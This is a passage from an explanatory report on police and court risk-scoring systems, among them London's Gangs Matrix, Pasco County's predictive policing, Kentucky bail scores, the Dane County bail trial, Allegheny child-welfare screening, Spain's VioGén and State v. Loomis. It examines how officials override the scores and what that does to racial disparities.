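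Suleiman's lawsuit later won other people the right to ask whether they were on the list, what data the police held and who had received it. The Met could refuse only for limited reasons, and the Information Commissioner could review a refusal. This was a large improvement, but people were unlikely to ask unless they already suspected they were listed. In MOPAC's 2021 survey, only 19% of adult Londoners had heard of the Matrix, and Liberty warned that hundreds of people might never learn that the police had listed them.

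Automatic notice would have reached them. The usual objection is that notice could warn criminals that the police are watching them. That is a good reason to delay notice during an investigation, but a weaker reason never to notify someone with a score of zero, and weaker still for people the police have already removed from the list.

People also had limited time to ask about their data. The Met stopped using the Matrix on 13 February 2024, kept the data for a year to answer requests, and planned to permanently delete it on 13 February 2025, so anyone who learns about the Matrix now is probably too late to make a request. Deletion prevents further misuse, but it also removes the evidence a person would need to link an eviction or years of police stops to the list.

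### The regulator and the lawsuit in London

Amnesty's criticism led the ICO to open an investigation in October 2017. Its enforcement notice of November 2018 gave the Met six months to explain more clearly what counts as a gang member, separate victims from suspected offenders, and erase informal lists of people who no longer qualified. The Independent reports that the ICO did not order the force to stop collecting the information.

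Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with gangs matrix enforcement notice* reports that the ICO had also found that nobody had assessed the list's effect on equality and that the list had lacked effective central oversight for several years. After the notice, the Met stopped sharing whole lists with its partners until they had signed new agreements. The ICO was satisfied and discharged the notice in February 2020.

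Less than three years later, in November 2022, the Met settled a lawsuit that Liberty had brought for Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST UK. The lawsuit challenged the list itself, whereas the regulator had enforced data protection law, and a force can store and share a list more carefully without having good grounds for putting people on it. A week before the hearing, the Met conceded that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully and that the Matrix breached the right to private and family life. It agreed to remove more than 1,000 people, over twice as many as the review of the green band had removed.

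The claimants had unusually good evidence of the racial pattern. Because the mayor's office had promised regular reviews, the ethnic make-up of the list was on record, and the Met accepted that its efforts to reduce the imbalance hadn't worked. The claimants also argued that the list discriminated, but the case settled, so no court ruled on that argument.

### What Pasco's residents won

Four residents, represented by the public interest law firm Institute for Justice, sued the sheriff in March 2021, six months after the newspaper's investigation. Only Taylor had been on the list herself; the others, including Jones and Deegan, were parents of people on it, according to the Institute's *As We Predicted … IJ Defeats Dystopian "Future Crime" Program* (2025). A judge refused to dismiss the case that August, but it took more than three more years to reach the eve of trial.

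During that time the lawyers obtained internal documents and hundreds of hours of footage from deputies' body cameras. *Case Closed*, the firm's account of the settlement (Wilson, 2024), quotes an email in which a deputy said the aim was to get targets "to move away or go to prison". A colleague's performance review listed helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses as his main achievement. Such evidence is much harder to dismiss than a family's recollection of a rude visit.

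In December 2024 the sheriff admitted three violations of the US Constitution. The checks had gone beyond the implied permission that lets anyone knock on a door, had interfered with family relationships, and had infringed the residents' liberty without due process. He promised never to revive the programme, and a federal court can enforce the promise.

The settlement cost $105,000, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. That is about $26,000 per resident if split equally. The money came from a risk fund run by the Florida sheriffs' association, so the payment gave Nocco's office little reason to change its behavior. The admissions and the court's supervision helped other families more than the money did.

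The admissions concerned the visits to these residents, not the scoring. Another sheriff could keep a similar list, send deputies less often and more politely, and argue that the settlement is irrelevant. No court ruled on the merits, so the case also set no precedent to counter that argument.

### Can one person's case repair a pattern?

Much in these two cases supports critics of individual remedies, who argue that a complaint can only put right what happened to the person who complains. Pasco's list named almost 1,000 people, at least one in ten of them under 18, but only four residents shared the payment. Suleiman's own complaint established only that he wasn't on the Matrix. Neither case produced a ruling on discrimination.

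Yet both programmes have ended, and in both places a lawsuit achieved more than official oversight had. Stopping a list helps everyone on it, including people who never knew about it, and the claimants didn't have to prove that it treated one group worse than another. The police admitted breaches of privacy in London and of constitutional limits on home visits in Florida, which would have been breaches whatever the victims' ethnicity. Suing over such breaches may be the most practical way for a claimant without figures for each group to attack a discriminatory practice.

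Both cases, though, involved more than one person's efforts. Reporters spent months obtaining and analysing Pasco's list before anyone sued. In London, UNJUST UK was itself a claimant, and the Youth Justice Legal Centre notes that Just for Kids also had permission to intervene. Someone with only a letter from the police and no organisation's support would probably have got no further than Suleiman did in his first 30 months.

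Group remedies can come too late. In 2021, CAIR Florida asked the sheriff for anonymous data on the race and age of the people listed, which could have allowed a direct test for discrimination. McGrory and Bedi had found no apparent racial skew in the overwhelmingly white county, although children seemed to be a priority. The sheriff refused the request. Southern Legal Counsel reports that an appeals court ruled that he had unlawfully withheld the records, but by then he had already ended the programme.

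His office had also kept a separate list of schoolchildren, based partly on grades, school discipline and histories of abuse. The US Justice Department later settled with the county's school district over discrimination against disabled students, including in referrals to the police. The settlement didn't directly address the sheriff's programme, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement*.

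A lawsuit over a police list is least useful against the system that replaces it. The Met now plans to identify the most violent people with a Violence Harm Assessment. If this relies on recorded violence instead of opinions about gang membership, it would remove one of the vaguest judgements in the old system, but it would still reflect whom the police suspect and arrest. On the day the Gangs Matrix ended, the claimants warned that its replacement would repeat the discrimination, according to Liberty's *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024). To prove this, they would need new figures and perhaps a new case.

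### Where such lists stand now

Los Angeles and Chicago had dropped their predictive policing programmes before Pasco settled, according to the Institute for Justice's *Florida Parents Partner with IJ to Shut Down Dystopian "Predictive Policing" Program* (2021). Most departments had used such software to choose places to patrol rather than people to visit. Evaluations of PredPol, a well-known product for choosing places, found no evidence that it prevented crime, according to Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues' *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026).

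Jorgensen and colleagues asked 15 British police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics to judge 13 police uses of AI. The participants were open to most of them. Mixed groups accepted crime hotspot mapping and live facial recognition in specific contexts with rigorous checks. But all four groups that assessed profiling individuals for risk said the police shouldn't use it at all, and they objected to the idea itself rather than to poor design.

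The organisers recruited mainly through a programme on racial disparities in policing, so these officers may be more sceptical than their colleagues. Still, half the participants worked for the police, and better human review would not have resolved their objection.

British forces can still profile people within the legal limits described earlier. The government has a standard for publishing how public bodies use algorithms, but police forces don't have to follow it, and only two police records had appeared under it by 2025. In most of the country, people have to find out whether their local force uses scoring before they can find out whether it has scored them.

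## Risk scores that officials may override

The police in London and Florida published little about what their judgement added to their scores. Courts and child welfare offices have much better data because they record both the software's score and the official's decision. Researchers can work out what would have happened if officials had always followed the score, and compare that with what officials did for each racial group. Judges in Kentucky widened a racial gap when they departed from a bail recommendation, while child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, narrowed one.

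Police make none of these decisions. A bail judge deals with someone the police have already arrested, and a child welfare worker decides whether to investigate a family. Officials also can't check a prediction the way a detective can check a face match. A call to an employer can show that a man wasn't at a robbery, but a judge can't confirm in advance that he will turn up for his trial. The studies can therefore show whether officials treat scores differently for different groups, but not how often a detective would reject a false face match.

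### How a score becomes a recommendation

From March 2011 to June 2013, court staff in Kentucky calculated a bail risk score for each arrested person by answering 12 yes-or-no questions and adding up the points (Albright 2024, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

A man scores 12, which is moderate risk, if he has another case pending (seven points), an earlier conviction for a minor offence (two), no verified local address for the past year (two) and no verified means of support (one). If he has also once missed a court date on a criminal charge, he scores 14, which is high risk. None of the questions is about race, but a pending case depends partly on whom the police arrest. Black defendants averaged 6.4 points and white defendants 5.3.

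Until June 2011, judges could hear the risk level but received no advice on how to use it. The state legislature then used the score to push judges towards releasing more people. A new law recommended that people at low or moderate risk not have to pay to leave jail, which Albright calls lenient bail. About 90% of cases qualified, whereas judges had previously granted lenient bail in 32%.

Judges made these decisions by phone, usually in a few minutes, after a court officer described the case. They could override the recommendation with only a few words, such as "flight risk", according to Albright's 2025 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. In the data, an override is a case in which the judge's decision differs from the recommendation.

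### Kentucky's judges and the racial gap

Before the law changed, judges gave lenient bail to about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. Albright compared the change in decisions for people who now qualified for the recommendation with the change for high-risk people, who didn't. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference also appeared between people with identical scores, so it wasn't because Black defendants had higher scores.

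If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so the judges' discretion accounts for about six points of it. Black defendants were still better off than before the law, but white defendants gained almost twice as much.

Albright found that the extra racial gap arose mostly because judges who saw many Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for all defendants, not because individual judges overrode it more readily when the defendant was Black. When she allowed each judge to have a different general response to the new law, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

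An invented example shows how this produces a gap. Two judges each see 1,000 people who qualify for lenient bail. Judge X follows the recommendation 80% of the time and Judge Y 40%, whatever the defendant's race.

| Defendants given lenient bail | Judge X | Judge Y | Both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 760 of 950 (80%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 1,000 of 1,550 (65%) |
| Black | 40 of 50 (80%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 200 of 450 (44%) |

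Neither judge treats Black and white defendants differently, yet the two courts together produce a gap of about 20 points. A Black defendant before Judge Y couldn't show that the judge had treated him worse than a white defendant. Only someone comparing the courts would see the pattern, much as the growth of Islington's gang list stood out only when compared with figures for the rest of London.

It isn't clear why judges with a higher share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When that share was 10 points higher, the response was about four points weaker. This relationship was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural, so differences between rural and urban areas could explain it. The racial analysis comes from the 2024 version of her working paper, while the main text of the 2025 version focuses on how much recommendations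 influence judges in general.

Albright found that, for people near the cut-off, the recommendation alone made lenient bail 30–40% more likely, even though most judges had already been hearing the risk levels. She suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because a judge who followed it can point to the legislature if a released person commits a crime.

Judges still set money bail in roughly half the cases where the law advised against it. In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac calculated that full compliance would have raised the share of people released before trial by 37 percentage points, but the actual increase was four points.

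### Sentencing in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac also studied Virginia, which gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for some felonies. The state wanted to send fewer low-risk people to prison. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. However, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. Their earlier working paper adds that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

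Part of the reason is that judges were also considering how much punishment defendants deserved. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a risk score, but judges often treat it as a reason for mercy. They gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores implied. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves less punishment than a man of 40, so the lighter sentence isn't a mistake in the way that accepting a wrong face match is.

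The freedom to override scores can also help some racial groups more than others. The abstract of Stevenson's 2021 lecture at the Harvard Data Science Initiative's 5th Anniversary Keynote reports racial disparities both in the score and in how judges applied it. Albright interprets the Virginia results as showing that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. If so, a fairer score would remove only some of the disparity in sentences.

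### What volunteers did with a score

Court records make it hard to separate a risk score's effect on a judge from the effect of everything else the judge knows. Ben Green, whose survey of oversight policies criticised rules requiring a human to make the final decision, ran an experiment with the computer scientist Yiling Chen to isolate the score's effect. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), more than 500 people recruited online read short profiles of real defendants, and some also saw a risk score. They all estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again before trial.

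Participants estimated risk more accurately with the score than without it, but less accurately than the score alone. They couldn't reliably judge their own accuracy or the software's. They also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race, which raised their estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. Because of this effect, which Green and Chen call a disparate interaction, a score that is equally accurate for two groups can still affect them unequally once people use it.

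These participants weren't judges, heard from no lawyers and put nobody in jail. They also assessed only the level of risk, whereas a judge has to weigh risk against liberty. A later experiment by Green and Chen suggests that a score can change that weighing too. According to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), risk scores changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations, which could undermine a policy's goals even when predictions became more accurate.

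### The randomised trial in Dane County

The most rigorous test took place in real hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. Commissioners there decide whether an arrested person can leave on a written promise to return (a signature bond) or must deposit cash. The county was considering the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, their risk of missing court and their risk of committing a new crime. It also flags people at higher risk of violence. A second formula turns these results into a recommendation.

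In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report that court clerks calculated the score for everyone but gave it to the commissioner only if the case number was even. This made it random whose score the commissioner saw. In every case the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and home.

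*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first 1,891 cases. Commissioners disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they couldn't see it and in 24.5% when they could. They would therefore have agreed with the software 70% of the time without seeing its recommendation. Without the cases in which the scores were hidden, a researcher might have wrongly concluded that the software determined three-quarters of the decisions.

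The officials were much more willing to override a strict recommendation than a lenient one. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports the same pattern among bail judges in another American study, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang.

| | Official was stricter than a lenient recommendation | Official was more lenient than a strict recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, recommendation hidden | 15% | 57% |
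| Dane County, recommendation shown | 11% | 48% |
| Bail judges in the NBER summary | 12% | 54% |

Seeing the score made little difference to the racial gap. In the interim data published by Imai and colleagues, commissioners without the score demanded cash from 27% of non-white people and 23% of white people. With the score, the figures were 26% and 25%, but with so few cases the change could easily be due to chance. In the same data, the score may also have widened the gap between men and women, because commissioners became more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky.

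The final report on the Dane County trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), confirmed that the score had modest effects on decisions. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner didn't. But new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly. Griffin and colleagues think that the score wasn't very good at distinguishing people by risk, and that only about 5% of those arrested would have behaved differently because of the bail decision.

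### Were the overrides any good?

To judge an override, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. If a judge sets cash bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose that in each half of a trial, 700 of every 1,000 people would behave well if released on a signature bond. Nobody can observe that number, but it cancels out when the two halves are compared, because random assignment made them alike. If officials who see the score release 560 people who then behave well, and officials who don't see it release 550, the score must have prevented ten unnecessary demands for cash per 1,000 people. Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the commissioners the score produced no significant change in their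 error rates.

They also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed every recommendation. More people would have had to pay cash unnecessarily, and the increase would have been especially large for non-white people. In Dane County, leaving the decision with a person therefore seems to have protected the group that the recommendations would have harmed most. One reason is that the software recommended cash in 36% of cases, while commissioners required it in 25%. The software might have compared better with a more lenient cut-off on the same score. An older language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the commissioners when the researchers gave it the same facts about each person, but that is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

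In their working paper *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges did no better than random choice. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. An average over all judges would have hidden this small group, just as average scores on face comparison tests hide a few people with exceptional ability.

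Two newer studies address weaknesses in this kind of evidence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated judges with different biases on the Dane County cases to test how far those biases could distort a trial's measured effect. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a trial of the same assessment in four Utah counties, where judges decide from an electronic file without a hearing, so the researchers could see everything the judge saw. In Dane County, researchers had no record of what the lawyers said, and a sensible override can look arbitrary when the reason for it, such as a defendant's new job, is missing from the data.

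### Allegheny County's call screeners

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, people phone a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. A call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report for investigation. Since 2016, software has used county records to score each report from 1 to 20, estimating the risk that the county will later place the child in foster care.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the screeners' decisions with those the score alone would have produced. According to Lee and colleagues, the racial gap in how often reports were screened in would have been 20% under the score alone, and the screeners reduced it to 9%. The screeners judged each report as a whole. The score relies on official records, and a family that has used many public services has more of them than a family that could pay for private help. A screener who has just spoken to the caller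 can see that an old record is irrelevant to the current report.

De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied decisions made while a technical fault was causing the system to show some screeners wrong scores. The screeners didn't know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Automation bias would have led to the opposite result. The study is also rare evidence, from work with real consequences, that people can notice when an individual score doesn't fit the case.

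Neither study shows that the screeners made the right decisions. A smaller gap could mean fewer pointless investigations of Black families, but it could also mean that some children in danger got no visit. The 20% figure describes a hypothetical system in which the score decided every case. Still, the Allegheny studies show that human review of software is not always a formality.

### Why discretion helped in one place and not another

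No study has tested why Allegheny's screeners narrowed a gap and Kentucky's judges widened one. The two results don't measure quite the same thing. Kentucky's recommendation would have treated 90% of people leniently, so almost any use of discretion could create inequality. Allegheny's score alone would have produced a large gap, which the screeners could reduce. The studies also suggest several other reasons for the difference.

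Information is probably the most important factor. Screeners heard the allegation and could compare it with the family's records, while the score used only the records. Angelova and colleagues found that the best judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked. But extra information isn't enough. The judges in the NBER summary could see details of the charges and aggravating factors such as mental health, and nine in ten still did worse than the algorithm. A reviewer may also give too much weight to a vivid detail that predicts little.

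The time an official has to decide also matters. A Kentucky judge had a few minutes on the phone and heard about the case secondhand. That is more time than the operator of a live camera gets, but less than a detective who can spend a week checking an alibi.

Bail judges hear about it when someone they released commits a crime, but they never learn whether someone they kept in jail would have behaved. According to Albright, Angelova and colleagues found that judges became harsher after the police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Elections add to the pressure to detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk people just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Crimes and missed court dates before trial hardly changed, so public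 scrutiny did not noticeably improve these judges' decisions.

Local habits explain most of Kentucky's extra gap and may also explain why many tools have so little effect. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied Travis County, Texas, which introduced a risk score overnight. Release without a cash payment rose by 6.5% and detention fell by 8.5%, but both effects vanished within two months, so researchers running a six-week trial would have reported success.

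Scores can also have little influence on experienced staff. Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two equally accurate models that gave more than 70% of applicants different scores, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. A better score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The admissions officers also had essays, references and school records to read, and they seem to have treated the score as only one piece of information among many. University admissions differ greatly from policing, but the result suggests that people who have a full file and are used to reading it don't simply follow a score.

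Some designers hope to direct human attention to the cases that most need it by having a program either withhold uncertain predictions and leave the decision to the official, or show them with a warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines both options under British law, with the risk of reoffending as one example. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are rare in the software's data. If uncertain predictions are withheld, members of those groups will get unaided human decisions, with whatever bias those bring, more often than other people. A rule that never mentions race could therefore amount to indirect discrimination. Sargeant and colleagues consider a warning easier to defend in law, but they don't claim that it leads to better decisions.

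### Spanish police and domestic violence

In Spain, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire in VioGén, a system the interior ministry launched in 2007. The questionnaire covers factors such as threats, weapons, jealousy and earlier assaults. The software then assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low, but they can't lower it.

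The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's risk level in about 95% of cases. This could be automation bias, but the figure can't prove it because, as the Dane County trial shows, some of those officers would have chosen the same level without any software. Officers also answer the software's questions themselves, so an officer who thinks a woman is in danger may already have recorded that in the answers. To find out how much the software influences officers, the ministry would have to ask some of them for their own rating before showing them the result.

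The main danger in VioGén is to a victim whom the software rates too low, whereas in face matching it is to an innocent person whom the software wrongly picks out. In 2024 the New York Times reported on a judicial review of 98 women who were killed after VioGén had assessed them. The review found that the system had rated 55 of them at low or negligible risk. Most women in the system receive low ratings, and even a good score will miss some killings, so this finding doesn't prove that the scores are useless. But an officer who overrode the score in those 55 cases might have saved a life.

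The rule that officers may only raise the level is a sensible response to this danger, because it stops a sceptical officer from reducing a woman's protection. But it can't help her if the officer already disbelieves her when marking the answers. The 95% figure also doesn't show whether officers raise the level as often for immigrant women, who may have to describe the violence in a second language, as for Spanish women. In 2025 Spain introduced a new version, VioGén 2, which removed the lowest risk level.

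### What Eric Loomis could find out

A person harmed by a risk score, or by an official's use of it, needs to know how the score works to challenge it. The leading American case on this began in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in 2013, when police linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the court received a report from COMPAS, the program whose scores journalists later found to be skewed against Black defendants. It rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned this when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

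Loomis knew his scores and could check the facts behind them, but he didn't know how COMPAS weighed them because its maker, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. He asked for a new sentencing hearing without the scores. He argued that courts must sentence people on accurate information and that he couldn't test the accuracy of a secret formula. He also objected that COMPAS assessed him by the behaviour of groups rather than his own, and that it took his sex into account.

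In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It didn't order Northpointe to reveal anything, and the sentence stood. Instead, the court limited what judges may do with the scores. They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Each report must also carry written warnings, which tell the judge that:

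- the method is secret
- the scores describe groups, not individuals
- nobody has checked the tool against Wisconsin's own population
- some studies suggest that it rates too many people from minorities as high risk
- its makers designed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing

The following year the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The Loomis ruling requires a human final decision and includes some features of meaningful human involvement, since the judge has authority, gives reasons and receives a list of the tool's weaknesses. The court's defenders can argue that Loomis lost very little. He could correct any false answer in the COMPAS report, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and a judge's unaided hunch about who is dangerous is at least as hard to inspect as COMPAS. Banning the scores might have left judges to rely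 on that hunch alone.

Critics doubt that the warnings change anything. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that the warnings don't tell judges how serious the criticisms are, and that judges lack the training to work this out and are under pressure to use the tools. A judge who reads that "some studies" have raised questions about race still doesn't know how much to discount a Black defendant's score. Shirley Abrahamson, a member of the court, agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

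The requirement to give independent reasons is also weak because a judge who has already seen the words "high risk" can nearly always find something in a criminal record to support a long sentence, and may sincerely believe that the score played no part. The volunteers who compared faces after seeing a "same person" label were in a similar position. An appeal court can read the judge's reasons but can't tell what the judge would have decided without the score. The Dane County researchers could estimate the score's effect across hundreds of cases, but not for one defendant.

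A public formula can do the same job as a secret one. Anyone can look up how the Public Safety Assessment works, and a Kentucky defendant could have added up his 12 answers and found a mistake. That would have helped him challenge the score, but not the override. If the judge set money bail against the recommendation and recorded only "flight risk" as the reason, the defendant had little to argue against.
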